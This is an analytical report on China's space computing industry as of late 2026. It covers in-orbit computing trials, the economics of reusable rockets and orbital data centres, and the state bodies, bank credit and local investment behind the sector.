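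The service is still experimental. More than 60 institutions have used the constellation for tests, and the cloud has had more than 100 users, for work such as data processing, distributed storage and 6G communications. ScienceNet's *全球首个太空算力云实现常态化在轨试验服务* (2026) reports that they have used its computers hundreds of times in total. That is only a few uses each on average, which looks more like a shared laboratory than a commercial cloud. This may be what researchers need, since they would otherwise have to build and launch their own satellite.

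ScienceNet also reports that large language models on the system produce 10 tokens per joule. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 50 joules, the energy a 10-watt lamp uses in five seconds. Tokens per joule is a more useful measure than peak computing power because it describes work done. But the report doesn't name the model, and a small model uses far less energy per token than a large one, so nobody can fairly compare the figure with a data centre's.

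Xinhua lists global coverage among the advantages of a space computing cloud over data centres on the ground, but ScienceNet puts Tiansuan's service coverage at just over 10 per cent. ScienceNet doesn't say whether this is a share of the Earth's surface or of the day. If it is a share of the day, a user could reach the service for about two and a half hours a day. Most users take coverage to mean continuous service, and Tiansuan is far from providing that, even though satellites eventually pass over nearly everywhere.

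### A robot controlled through orbit

ADA Space has tried something more like an orbital data centre. In January 2026 it announced that it had uploaded Alibaba's general-purpose language model Qwen3 to its satellites (Xinhua, *China's tech firm deploys AI model in orbit*, 2026). At the April conference Liu Jingjing, the company's chief operating officer, described a further test with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which a person gave an instruction in ordinary language, the system used computing power in orbit, and a humanoid robot on the ground carried out the instruction.

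Yang's account of the test omits the date, response time, number of attempts, task, and how the work was divided between the model in orbit and the robot. Most likely the model turned the sentence into a list of actions, and the robot's own computer handled balance and movement, which need corrections many times a second. If so, the test is a real but modest achievement, showing that a model in orbit can receive a request and send back a usable answer.

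Liu said the technology could keep robots working in rescues, on the high seas and in unmanned mines. A radio signal travels to a satellite 500 kilometres overhead and back in about three thousandths of a second, so distance causes little delay. The obstacle is that the satellite passes out of view within ten minutes or so. A robot that has to keep working needs another satellite to take over each time, with the same model loaded and a record of what the robot was doing.

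The robot could instead carry a smaller model itself, or use an ordinary internet satellite to reach a bigger model in a data centre on the ground. In the second case, the communications link provides all the coverage. A computer in orbit would only remove the trip from the satellite to the data centre, typically saving a fraction of a second, which hardly matters for an instruction such as "pick up the box". The wide coverage that Zhao listed as an advantage of space computing is therefore mostly an advantage of satellites in general. Computing in orbit adds to that advantage when the link to the ground is missing, overloaded or too slow for the job.

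### When processing in orbit is worth it

Chen, Song and Zhang reach a similar conclusion about the industry as a whole in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. They say its value lies in situations where coverage has gaps, data links are limited or tasks are urgent. They propose combining computing in orbit with cooperation between space and ground, so that each does the work it suits.

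Their argument is strongest when the three situations coincide. For example, a ship might be in trouble in a remote ocean with no ground network, and the only satellite nearby might take radar images too large to send unprocessed in time for the rescuers. The November fire is a weaker case because a satellite photographing north-west China may already be within range of a Chinese ground station. It could then start sending the image almost at once, and computers on the ground could look for smoke.

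On this view, the time from a fire starting to a warning arriving would be a better measure of success than the amount of computing in orbit. So would the share of useful observations that reach a customer. Li seems to agree in part. He told China Daily in July that the central challenge was to unlock the value of the data, and that adding satellites would bring diminishing returns once coverage was sufficient.

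Chen, Song and Zhang also list obstacles: launch costs, chip performance, satellite manufacturing, communication between satellites, ground facilities, and a shortage of profitable applications. They recommend coordinating state and commercial space programmes, securing radio frequencies and orbits, and reassessing the risks as the industry develops. A better on-board computer wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the satellite, such as launch costs.

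Wang Shangguang, who heads the computer science school at the university behind Tiansuan, told the April conference that differing protocols keep China's space and ground networks apart. He said its satellites, which he called "silly", "sluggish" and "dull", vary so much in ability that they merely coexist even when linked. The computers in orbit are too weak for the work, and those on the ground can't reach it. He wants engineers to design the hardware, operating systems and algorithms together.

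His university develops an operating system for satellites, so he has a stake in that remedy. The evidence still supports much of his diagnosis. The reported link test included only six of Three-Body's first 12 satellites, and no published test shows a Three-Body satellite passing work to a Tiansuan one. Customers can't yet simply request the nearest suitable satellite without regard to who owns it.

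Common standards would help, but they may force designers to commit to protocols before anyone knows which approach works best. With a few dozen satellites in orbit, some duplication is probably useful. It becomes a bigger problem when companies start building constellations of hundreds, because laser terminals are hard to replace after launch.

Another group now plans to build the kind of system Wang asked for. On 9 November 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' aerospace information institute and its commercial partners announced Nebula, a planned constellation that would schedule computers in space and on the ground as one network (CCTV News, 2026, *“星云星座计划”发布 我国太空算力网加快部署*). Users would use it like an ordinary cloud service. There is no test in orbit to report yet.

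## Can reusable rockets make computing in orbit affordable?

Three-Body has 14 satellites in orbit and aims for about 1,000 by 2032. Reusable rockets could cut the launch cost per kilogram by perhaps half, which would help any constellation, but orbital data centres need a much larger cut. If launch costs $5,000 per kilogram today, the price would have to fall by about 95 per cent just to match the cost of electricity on the ground.

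### Where the saving comes from

Most satellite launchers have two main stages. The first lifts the rocket through the thick lower atmosphere and drops away after a few minutes, and the second carries the satellites to orbit. According to China Economic Net's *四十天两次回收成功，中国可回收火箭跑到哪一步了？* (2026), the first stage accounts for about 70 per cent of a rocket's cost. Reusing it spreads that cost over several launches.

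Suppose a rocket costs 100 units, 70 for the first stage and 30 for everything else. If the first stage flies n times and refurbishing it costs 7 units per flight (a tenth of a new stage), each launch costs 30 + 70/n + 7.

A reusable rocket also carries less payload. The first stage has to save propellant for the return and carry extra equipment, such as steering fins and landing legs. The state-built Long March 12B can put about 20 tonnes into low orbit if it discards its first stage, but 12 tonnes if it recovers the stage, a loss of 40 per cent. The table compares that loss with a smaller one of 15 per cent.

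| Flights per first stage | Cost per launch | Cost per kg, 15% payload loss | Cost per kg, 40% payload loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not recovered | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 72 | 85 | 120 |
| 5 | 51 | 60 | 85 |
| 10 | 44 | 52 | 73 |
| 25 | 40 | 47 | 66 |

With the heavier loss, flying a stage only twice costs more per kilogram than throwing it away after one flight. Most of the benefit comes in the first ten flights, because after that the second stage and refurbishment make up most of the cost. The cost of refurbishment matters as much as the number of flights. If refurbishment cost half as much as a new stage, the cost per kilogram would still be 120 after ten flights with the 40 per cent loss.

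At the April conference, Zhang Xiaodong, who designs LandSpace's Zhuque-3 rocket, put the launch cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 at just under $3,000 per kilogram without reuse and about $1,700 after many reuses (Tianjiang Shuo, *Zhuque-3 to Sprint for Reuse Testing in First Half of 2026*). He called this a saving of nearly 50 per cent, though it is closer to 43 per cent. Both percentages are within the range the table gives for ten flights.

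### Enough flights to fill

Reuse also needs many customers, because much of the cost is the same however often the rocket flies. The Long March 10B, another state rocket, lands in a net on a 144-metre ship that displaces about 25,000 tonnes. The ship also relies on tugs, escort vessels, tracking and port facilities (Sima Dada, 2026, *第一已经没了，朱雀三号和长十二甲为何还要再战？*). If all this cost 100 million yuan a year, for illustration, it would add 20 million yuan to each launch at five launches a year and 2 million at fifty.

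The net does save weight, because the rocket needs no landing legs. But a rocket with legs can land on a simple pad, and Falcon 9 has shown that legs work for frequent reuse. Which method is cheaper will depend partly on how often the ship is used.

Zhang thinks there will be more than enough demand. He calculated that launching 220,000 satellites would take about 500 medium or large rockets a year for seven to ten years. China launched 92 rockets of all sizes in 2025, carrying 371 satellites. His figures imply 44 to 63 satellites per launch, compared with an average of four in 2025, so both the rockets and the way companies pack them would have to change. He also estimated that a factory making 25 rockets a year could support 50 launches in the first year it makes reusable ones and nearly 100 in the second.

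A manager at the rocket company Galactic Energy was less sure about demand. He told a conference in May that rockets need payloads and that the market for satellite applications had not fully developed (Wu and Ma, 2026, *技术多元、应用牵引、协同共生*). He and Zhang can both be right, since many of the 220,000 satellites exist only in plans, and their owners may never have the money to launch them.

### Two recoveries and no reflight

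China's first two attempts to land the first stage of an orbital rocket, both in December 2025, failed. Zhuque-3's engine relit about 3.3 kilometres above the ground but then burned abnormally, its chief commander said in Global Times' *Zhuque-3 chief commander reveals cause of Y1 rocket's failed recovery* (2026). Later that month, one of the three engines for the state-built Long March 12A's final burn didn't relight, according to a report cited in Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026).

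The table gives the main flights from then until September 2026 by rockets with a first stage meant for reuse.

| Date | Rocket | Developer | Reached orbit | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | Yes | Crashed near the edge of the pad |
| 23 December 2025 | Long March 12A | State-owned CASC | Yes | Crashed about 5 km from the target |
| 3 April 2026 | Tianlong-3 | Space Pioneer | No | Lost when the launch failed |
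| 1 June 2026 | Long March 12B | State-owned CASC | Yes | No recovery attempt |
| 10 July 2026 | Long March 10B | State-owned CASC | Yes | Caught in a net at sea |
| 19 August 2026 | Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | Yes | Landed on legs, fell over later |
| 1 September 2026 | Pallas-1 | Galactic Energy | Yes | No recovery planned |

Tianlong-3 failed on the day Zhao Ce spoke in Beijing. The developers of two of the successful new rockets put reaching orbit ahead of landing. The Long March 12B carried internet satellites for the Thousand Sails constellation on its first flight and did not try to land, according to Space Daily's *In June 2026, China rolled its brand-new Long March 12B* (2026). Galactic Energy planned to add controlled re-entry and landing over the two or three missions after Pallas-1's debut. Another private rocket, iSpace's Hyperbola-3, was due to debut in 2026 but was still in development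 in August.

The July recovery was China's first. The Long March 10B's first stage slowed from nearly two kilometres a second, almost hovered over the ship and dropped into the net, where hooks and steel cables held it. Lou Luliang, the rocket's chief designer, said in CCTV's *我国成功突破火箭回收技术* (2026) that his team had designed it for ten uses. He hoped it would fly again within a few months to half a year, by about January 2027. Wall (2026) reported a plan to refly it by the end of 2026 in *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time*.

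Zhuque-3's first stage landed successfully in August after LandSpace simplified the landing burn to use fewer engines. Li Hailun's *中国首次火箭陆地回收成功* (2026) also describes a new safety system that lets the rocket predict where it will come down. Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026) reports that the stage landed smoothly in Minqin County, Gansu, while the second stage delivered a satellite to orbit.

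A second Long March 12A was due to fly no earlier than 3 November. On 6 December Nexithon Technologies still counted only two recovered boosters (first stages) in China, neither of which had flown again.

### LandSpace's timetable

In April, Zhang said LandSpace would try to recover a Zhuque-3 first stage in the first half of 2026 and, if that went well, attempt the first reuse in the fourth quarter. LandSpace succeeded in the recovery seven weeks after the end of June. That is a small delay for a new rocket, especially since SpaceX needed more than a dozen recovery tests over four years before its landings became reliable.

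Reuse is further behind. *Zhuque-3 Booster Damaged After First Successful Landing* (Jack C., 2026) reports that the stage stood for at least four hours and then fell over, damaging its upper propellant tank and the section that connects it to the second stage. Jack C. thinks the recovery team may have brought it down deliberately because the legs were weakening. Zhuque-3's fourth flight, expected in the first half of 2027, had been the most likely to use a recovered stage. It may now need a new stage or have to wait for one recovered from the third flight.

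The engines are in better condition. LandSpace removed all nine, took them apart for inspection at its factory in Huzhou, replaced or tightened some clamps and fasteners, and fired each engine again. Science and Technology Daily reported on 20 November that their performance was close enough to the preflight data for reuse. Jack C. had seen two deformed engine nozzles in photographs, so either LandSpace repaired them or the damage was slighter than it looked.

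CCTV News' *朱雀三号回收发动机再次点火试车* (2026) reports that one test firing of recovered Zhuque-3 engines lasted about 185 seconds, longer than the 137 seconds the first stage fired before separating in flight. The engines will be installed on later Zhuque-3 rockets. Flying them again would be a meaningful step, although reusing engines on a new stage saves less than reusing the whole stage.

The inspection took three months from landing to announcement, which is too slow for frequent flights. Some of that time was needed only because LandSpace had never examined a flown engine of this type and didn't know which checks it could skip. Jiao Yamin, a manager at the engine factory, said deciding how deeply to inspect was the hardest part. She hopes that after a few rounds, staff can do simple checks at the landing site and fly the stage again. Neither article gives the cost of the work, so it is too early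 to say whether a figure like the example's 7 units is realistic.

### Capacity and price

These are design figures for payload to low orbit, except that a Long March 10B has already flown and returned its stage.

| Rocket | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuque-3, planned larger version | – | 18.3 tonnes |
| Long March 10B | – | 16 tonnes |
| Long March 12B | About 20 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
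| Long March 12A | 9 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| Pallas-1 | 5–7 tonnes | – |

Launching orbital data centres would cost more per kilogram than these figures suggest. Zhang recommended the sunlit dawn-dusk orbits for computing satellites, but rockets need more energy to reach them. The Long March 12B can carry 20 tonnes to an orbit at 200 kilometres. Even without recovering its first stage, it can carry only about 12 tonnes to a Sun-synchronous orbit at 500 kilometres, the type that includes dawn-dusk orbits. At the same launch price, each kilogram costs about two-thirds more. The Long March 12A's payload falls from 9 tonnes to 3, which triples the cost per kilogram.

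At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt of computing would need 10,000 tonnes of satellites. Even at its full 16-tonne payload, the Long March 10B would need 625 launches to carry them, almost seven times as many as China made in 2025.

Prices are harder to determine than payloads. In the published summary of his speech, Zhang gives the cost of Falcon 9 but not of Zhuque-3. His American figures are costs, and a launch company's price would also include its profit. The example below therefore assumes a price of $5,000 per kilogram, which is not a quote from any Chinese company.

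### A break-even example

If a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt its computers use, launching it at $5,000 per kilogram costs $50,000 per kilowatt. On the ground, a one-kilowatt computer running continuously for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $2,600 at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. Launch alone therefore costs about 19 times as much as the electricity it would save, and its price would have to fall to about $260 per kilogram for the two to be equal.

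Reusing only the first stage can't bring launch costs down to $260 per kilogram. Even if the stage lasted forever, needed no refurbishment and didn't reduce the payload, the remaining 30 per cent of the rocket would still cost $1,500 per kilogram. Reaching $260 would require a rocket that also reuses its second stage, or one far cheaper to build for its size. The five-year plan calls for a reusable heavy rocket but sets no date for it.

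The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below except the last changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Break-even launch price per kg |
|---|---|
| Original example | $263 |
| Electricity at $0.12 per kWh | $526 |
| Satellite of 5 kg per kW | $526 |
| Satellite of 34–59 kg per kW | $77–45 |
| Three years of service instead of five | $158 |
| Future electricity bills discounted at 8% a year | $210 |
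| 20% more electricity on the ground, for cooling and other overheads | $315 |
| Those overheads, plus a share of the ground building and its equipment | $649 |

Satellite mass makes the largest difference. The range of 34 to 59 kilograms comes from Turyshev's one-megawatt design, so the example's figure of 10 kilograms is optimistic. Discounting matters because a satellite operator pays for launch at the start, while the operator of a data centre on the ground pays for electricity over time.

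The last row includes the building, power supply and cooling equipment, which are assumed to cost $10,000 per kilowatt and last 15 years, so a third of their cost falls within the satellite's five-year life. Including them is fair because a satellite needs no land or grid connection, and doing so more than doubles the break-even launch price.

But at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a satellite that cost more than $649 per kilogram to build, excluding its AI chips, would use up the entire saving before launch. Most satellites have cost far more than that. For orbital data centres, making satellites cheaper is at least as important as making rockets cheaper, and mass-producing satellites may matter more than successfully landing another rocket.

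Short hardware life adds to the cost. When AI chips on the ground fail or become outdated, the owner can replace them and keep the building. In orbit, unless someone develops a cheap way to service satellites, the owner has to launch new panels and radiators along with the new chips. The owner can delay replacing them, but then has to compete using older chips.

In-orbit processing is much easier to justify at today's prices. On the same assumptions, including a one-kilowatt computer on an Earth-observing satellite would add $50,000 to the launch cost. That could be good value if the computer delivered fire warnings hours earlier or saved the operator from building more ground stations.

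### When could the costs meet?

Chinese forecasts put cost parity with computing on the ground well after the current five-year plan ends in 2030. According to Yang, Song Zhengji, a researcher at the Beijing institute that designs spacecraft for the state programme, told the conference in April that building computing in space cost about ten times as much as on the ground. Song said it might take about another ten years to reach the same cost. Chinascope's *China Advances “Space Computing” to Support Future AI and Data Needs*, which summarises a People's Daily article of 10 April, gives about 15 years for a space computing centre to reach parity but doesn't name the source of the estimate.

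The two forecasts may be compatible, since the summary's "within about 15 years" includes Song's date of around 2036 as well as 2041. If the gap starts at tenfold, closing it in ten years would require the cost in orbit to fall by about 21 per cent a year relative to the cost on the ground. Closing it in 15 years would require a relative fall of about 14 per cent a year. Computing on the ground is also getting cheaper, so the cost in orbit would have to fall faster than this in absolute terms.

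Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google are more optimistic about launch prices, which they project could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if the past trend continues. At that price, they estimate, launching and running an orbital data centre might cost roughly as much per kilowatt each year as the energy for a similar one on the ground. The $200 figure is close to the break-even price in the example because both calculations compare launch mainly with energy.

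Song's tenfold cost gap seems to include much more than launch. Van Berkel's figures for a data centre on the ground come to about $38,000 to $63,000 per kilowatt, including five years of energy. Ten times that is $380,000 to $630,000. Launching 10 kilograms per kilowatt at $5,000 per kilogram would cost $50,000, only 8 to 13 per cent of that total. With Turyshev's heavier satellite, launch would cost $170,000 to $295,000 per kilowatt, or about a quarter to three-quarters of the total.

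Yang doesn't report how Song arrived at the factor of ten, so this comparison is rough. It still suggests that cheaper rockets would close only part of the gap. Closing the rest would require lighter and cheaper satellites, longer service lives, or chips that do more computing per watt. More efficient chips would also help data centres on the ground, so they would narrow the gap only if computing in orbit benefited more.

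Google's date depends on launch prices falling very low, mostly on American rockets. A Chinese operator would need similar prices on Chinese rockets, but none of these had reflown a recovered first stage by early December 2026. Song's ten-year timeline therefore looks optimistic for orbital data centres that have to compete on price, and even 15 years would require progress on satellites as well as rockets.

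## What has the state done to build the industry, and who pays?

Since April 2026 the Chinese state has supported space computing mainly through new organisations, bank credit and local investment funds. MIIT has not yet followed Zhao Ce's speech with a policy for the industry. Most of the announced money comes from state-owned or state-linked lenders and investors, and few companies have named a paying customer.

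### The missing policy

By early December, no published report showed that MIIT had issued the policies Zhao promised in April. The ministry's September sector plan has only one clause on the subject, and Zhao has continued to describe the policies as still to come. People's Daily's *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026) cited him in July as saying China needed to improve its policy system for space computing.

At a computing conference in Langfang, near Beijing, in September, he was more specific about the ministry's plans for computing in general. *全国算力网建设迎重大进展，太空算力从概念走向落地* (Zhu, 2026) reports that he said the ministry would issue a guide to computing standards and draft a policy on combining computing with communications networks. On space computing, he said only that the ministry would develop the technology and cultivate the industry in an orderly, forward-looking way, which is close to what he said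 in April.

The standards guide could still help if it covers satellites, because manufacturers would then know how an orbital computer should connect to ground networks. The ministry's *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* also encourages banks to support the information and communications industry and promises help with land, electricity and radio frequencies, but reserves none of this for space computing.

MIIT has gone further with the satellite internet of things, which connects devices such as animal trackers through satellites. Yang reports that in May the ministry approved the first commercial trial, which Guodian Gaoke will run for two years. A similar licence to sell computing from orbit would be better evidence of government support than further speeches.

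People's Daily reports that more than ten companies, including LandSpace, the satellite maker GalaxySpace and the telecoms supplier ZTE, have taken on projects from a list of ten research challenges. The challenges cover satellites, chips, networking, software and applications. The article doesn't say who issued the list, how much money comes with it or when the results are due.

### Two committees

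The CAICT-backed Space Computing Professional Committee, founded on the day of Zhao's speech, includes senior scientists, companies, research institutes and financial organisations. According to Ma, it will prepare standards, promote research on chips, laser links, cooling and solar power, and invite proposals for trial uses, from disaster response to deep-space exploration.

The committee can draft standards and introduce companies to one another. It can't license satellites or assign frequencies, which are MIIT's responsibilities, and it has no publicly reported budget for grants.

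A second body, the Space Computing Working Committee of the China Computer Industry Association, held its inaugural meeting on 3 June under the guidance of MIIT's electronic information department. SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push* reports that the committee elected Wang Jianyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as chairman and had received more than 100 membership applications. The applicants' work ranges from radiation-hardened chips to launch services.

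SpaceNews is only partly right to describe the computer association's committee as more focused on hardware and CAICT's as more concerned with standards, applications and links to the ground, because the CAICT committee's programme starts with chips, lasers and cooling. A chip company would probably want to join both.

For now, the overlap means little more than extra meetings for members. It would be a bigger problem if the committees recommended incompatible standards and manufacturers had to choose between them. But both committees have ties to MIIT, so the ministry could settle such a dispute without negotiating with another agency.

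### Three projects in Beijing

The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center opened in Haidian on 29 June. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation*, report that the city's economy and information technology bureau approved it and that the company Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian operates it. The centre has an expert committee of 30 and an alliance with 108 prospective members.

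The centre's most useful contribution may be shared testing. It plans to open ground facilities to other companies, and at the launch it presented a trial version of a platform that connects satellites, ground stations and simulators. The Beijing Municipal Government expects this to make it easier for companies to test their equipment in orbit. A chip start-up could then test a product without building a satellite. The centre also released a framework of open-source standards for satellite operating systems, work similar to the CAICT committee's.

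The institute in Yizhuang has closer ties to CAICT. In September, CAICT set up a joint laboratory with the Beijing Space Intelligent Computing Research Institute, which appears to be the Yizhuang institute. According to Zhu, the laboratory will test technologies and applications and develop evaluation standards.

Beijing's science and technology commission supports a third effort, a consortium that wants to build an orbital data centre. It is organised around the Xingchen Weilai institute (北京星辰未来空间技术研究院), which also controls the start-up Orbital Chenguang. Beijing News' *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天”* (2026) reports that the consortium grew from 24 members to 54 in its first year, and that the city has made the data centre a priority in its own plans for 2026–2030. The project therefore has firmer political support in Beijing than space computing has in the national plan.

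### CNSA's feasibility study

CNSA's study could matter more than any of these bodies, because it could lead to a constellation that the central government pays for. The study had just begun in April, and no published report gives a result, a budget or a number of satellites.

In *China starts feasibility study for space-based intelligent computing constellation*, Yu Guobin of CNSA gives three reasons for space computing. First, data centres on the ground use a lot of energy and land, are expensive to cool and have limited coverage. Second, processing data in orbit would ease the downlink bottleneck. Third, China needs a worldwide computing network for national purposes such as emergency response, ocean observation and polar expeditions.

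Yu's reasons imply different customers. A constellation meant to relieve data centres on the ground has to attract users who could buy the same computing more cheaply on Earth. But a government can pay for disaster warnings or polar coverage as an unprofitable public service, as it does for weather satellites. Yu's second and third reasons are therefore the stronger case for a state constellation, though they would justify a much smaller one than the first reason would.

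A state constellation could help private companies if CNSA bought satellites and computing services from them, since most of them lack a dependable customer. If CNSA gave the work to the big state contractors instead, the constellation could hurt private companies by creating a competitor that didn't need to earn a return. SpaceNews reports that one of those contractors, CASC, is already calling for gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space during 2026–2030.

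### The 57.7 billion yuan

The largest sum in Chinese space computing is the 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion) that Orbital Chenguang announced in April. Foreign reports made the money sound secure. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) called it "financing commitments" from state-owned or state-linked banks, and China in Space's headline, *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*, suggested that the money had already been provided.

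The Chinese description is weaker. Shanghai Securities News's *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮* reports that the company had signed strategic credit agreements with banks or obtained letters of intent. The total covers both, and the article doesn't say how much is in each. The banks include Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of Communications, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, China CITIC Bank and China Merchants Bank.

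A strategic credit agreement usually sets a limit on what a bank is prepared to lend. The company still has to apply for each loan, and the bank can refuse if the project looks too risky or the company has too little collateral. A letter of intent commits the bank to even less. No published report shows that Orbital Chenguang has borrowed any of the money.

Orbital Chenguang also could not easily afford to borrow the full amount. It dates only from late 2024 and is still testing its technology. At an illustrative interest rate of 3 per cent, it would owe 1.7 billion yuan a year in interest. ADA Space, one of the more established private satellite companies, had total revenue of 703 million yuan in 2025.

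Orbital Chenguang doesn't yet need most of the 57.7 billion yuan in announced credit. Its three-stage plan calls for a first constellation with 200 kilowatts of power by 2027, a second by 2030 that would also process data from the ground, and large data centres assembled in orbit by 2035. The first test satellite, Chenguang-1, weighs about 400 kilograms and has a peak power of 6 kilowatts, so the first stage would take about 34 such satellites. Xu Guoguang, who designs the Gravity-1 rocket, put the usual Chinese launch cost to a 500-kilometre Sun-synchronous orbit at about 40,000 yuan per kilogram. At that price, launching all 34 would cost about 540 million yuan, less than 1 per cent of the credit. The company plans to use a higher orbit, which would cost somewhat more.

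The plan's final stage, however, calls for several data centres of about a gigawatt each. If the company spent all 57.7 billion yuan of its credit on launches at the same price, it could put up about 1,440 tonnes. Satellites with the same power per tonne as Chenguang-1 would then provide about 22 megawatts, or roughly a fiftieth of one data centre, and no money would be left to build them. The credit is therefore far more than the current work needs, but far too little for the final stage.

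The schedule may also slip. Chenguang-1 provides 3 per cent of the power planned for the end of 2027. In November Zhang Shancong, who heads both the company and the institute, said the consortium would speed up work on a second-generation test satellite in 2027 and move towards small-scale demonstrations. He did not mention the 200-kilowatt constellation in his published remarks.

In a later deal, Agricultural Bank of China and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China each agreed in September to provide 5 billion yuan of credit for Space String, a planned constellation of more than 1,000 satellites. Hu (2026), in *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天*, reports that the first instalment is 500 million yuan from each bank, so only a tenth of the credit is available for the first phase. Hu doesn't report that the developers have drawn it.

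Caixin's *Chinese Lenders Chase Commercial-Space Boom* (2026) describes banks increasing credit to commercial space as a whole after a rocket launched 20 internet satellites in July. The banks are not singling out computing. Internet constellations are easier to lend to because they already have satellites in orbit and a service people are used to paying for.

### Investors and local governments

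Equity investment is better evidence of confidence than a credit line, because investors lose their money if the company fails. Orbital Chenguang completed three equity rounds in about three months. The investors in May were four funds linked to Beijing's city government or its technology districts, and a later round included Baidu's venture capital arm. The company hasn't disclosed how much it raised.

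| Recipient | Kind of money | Announced amount |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | Credit agreements and letters of intent | 57.7 billion yuan |
| Space String's two developers | Credit agreements | 10 billion yuan, of which 1 billion in the first instalment |
| Zhongke Xingyun | Registered capital | 1.5 billion yuan |
| Zhongke Tiansuan | Equity | Hundreds of millions of yuan |
| Shanghai Bailing Aerospace | Early-stage funding | Tens of millions of yuan |
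| Orbital Chenguang | Equity, over three rounds | Not disclosed |

Zhongke Tiansuan, a Beijing company that wants 10,000 Chinese-made AI chips in orbit by 2030, has investors from other cities, including Shanghai Future Industry Fund and Shenzhen Capital Group, according to Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026). At least five Chinese companies and projects have *Tiansuan*, roughly "computing in the sky", in their names, so the word alone doesn't show that they have the same owner.

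Much of the equity in Zhongke Xingyun, the company set up in Hefei to build the Nebula constellation, is public money. Ji (2026), in *注册资本达15亿元，谁在切入“太空算力网”建设？*, lists three Hefei investment vehicles that together hold nearly 43 per cent, or about 640 million yuan of the registered capital. Five listed companies hold another 27 per cent. They include the chipmaker Hygon, the server maker Sugon and a maker of data-centre cooling equipment, all of which could also sell to the project. Registered capital is the amount shareholders have promised, and Chinese law generally gives them up to five years to pay it.

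Hefei is investing to attract an industry as well as to profit from satellites. The city already has more than 190 companies and institutions in commercial space, and a large constellation would give them work. Hefei could therefore gain factories and jobs even if the constellation never made much money from computing, which makes the city a more patient investor than most private funds.

Other local governments offer grants or include space computing in their own plans. Songjiang, in Shanghai, pays subsidies by satellite weight, which would help any satellite company. Jiangsu's 2026–2028 plan for commercial space targets space computing more specifically. TMTPost's *江苏：推进太空计算全链条降本，支持太空超算中心等前瞻性试验建设* (2026) reports that the province will support in-orbit tests of Chinese AI chips and servers, efforts to cut the cost of space computing, and experimental work on a supercomputing centre in space.

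### Shanghai's two constellations

Shanghai has two large projects. Xingshu ("Star Hub"), announced in July, is run jointly by Fudan University and the company Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan. Ji reports that it is meant to be the city's flagship computing constellation. According to Ling (2026), in *China targets new space-based computing network*, Fudan professor Chi Nan said it would eventually have about 1,000 satellites and rent out computing by the hour to governments, researchers and companies in energy, shipping and finance.

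The other project, Pearl, followed in September. Its lead company is Dongfang Tiansuan, whose computers are on six of the satellites ADA Space launched in October. Its academic partner is Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The gigawatt-scale ambition in the headline of Scarlett Yu's *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites* (2026) appears to refer to Pearl. A gigawatt is 5,000 times the power Orbital Chenguang plans for its first constellation.

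The published accounts don't give a budget for either project. Until one appears, the gigawatt figure is better treated as an ambition than as a construction plan. Xingshu has proposed a business model, hourly rental, but Ling doesn't report any signed customers.

### Who will buy the computing?

Lu Jianhua, the Tsinghua professor who warned in April about heat, told People's Daily that people agreed China should pursue space computing but were still working out how. Gao Hui, deputy chief engineer at GalaxySpace, said at the June forum in Beijing that the industry had to find a business model that pays for itself, because otherwise nobody would see the value.

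Some of the investors agree. Geovis (中科星图), the listed company with the largest stake in Zhongke Xingyun, warned in a stock exchange announcement that the core technology had not had large-scale engineering tests in orbit and that the market had yet to test the business model. Listed companies have to disclose risks, so some of this is routine, but it is still more candid than most of the speeches. Investors were enthusiastic, and Geovis shares rose more than 15 per cent in the five trading days after the announcement, though this is not evidence of customer demand.

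Lu also said that 90 per cent of remote-sensing satellites are idling in orbit, and blamed the hours it takes to download and process their data. If that is right, on-board computers could make existing satellites much more valuable. But satellites might also be idle because too few people want to buy their images, and faster processing wouldn't fix that.

Remote sensing is nonetheless the most plausible early market, because operators already have a product that on-board computing can improve. Song Bingchen, a co-founder of Dongfang Xinglian, one of Space String's developers, told Hu that the aim for the next two or three years was to add computing to conventional remote-sensing satellites. Customers would then pay for a better image service, and operators wouldn't have to persuade anyone to move ordinary computing into space.

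Song expects to look for business first in developed countries, then in the Middle East and Central Asia, and last in China. Song says this is because data centres in developed countries are under more pressure and the company already has experience abroad. The project has credit from two Chinese state banks, yet this order suggests that at least one developer doesn't think China's computing shortage is severe enough to bring in the first customers.

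Emergency response clearly benefits from fast results but has fewer possible buyers. People's Daily says that satellites can deliver disaster information within minutes and that this has begun to form a viable business, but it doesn't name a customer or a contract. The buyer would usually be a government agency. Fires and floods are irregular, so an operator would probably need an annual fee for being available rather than a payment for each alert.

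Telecoms could provide larger and steadier contracts. China Mobile has worked on space computing since 2023 and plans a system to schedule work across computers on satellites and on the ground. Its research institute was one of the first users of Chenguang-1, which professional users have tried with six AI models. Beijing News describes this as testing and doesn't say whether anyone paid. If China Mobile became a regular customer, a state company would be buying from constellations that state banks and local governments had helped to finance. The revenue would be real, but it would be weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a private company that had other options.

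A shipping company might pay for computing that combines satellite images with weather forecasts along its routes, but it is harder to explain why banks are on Xingshu's list of customers. They already have access to data centres on the ground, and few of their tasks start with satellite data.

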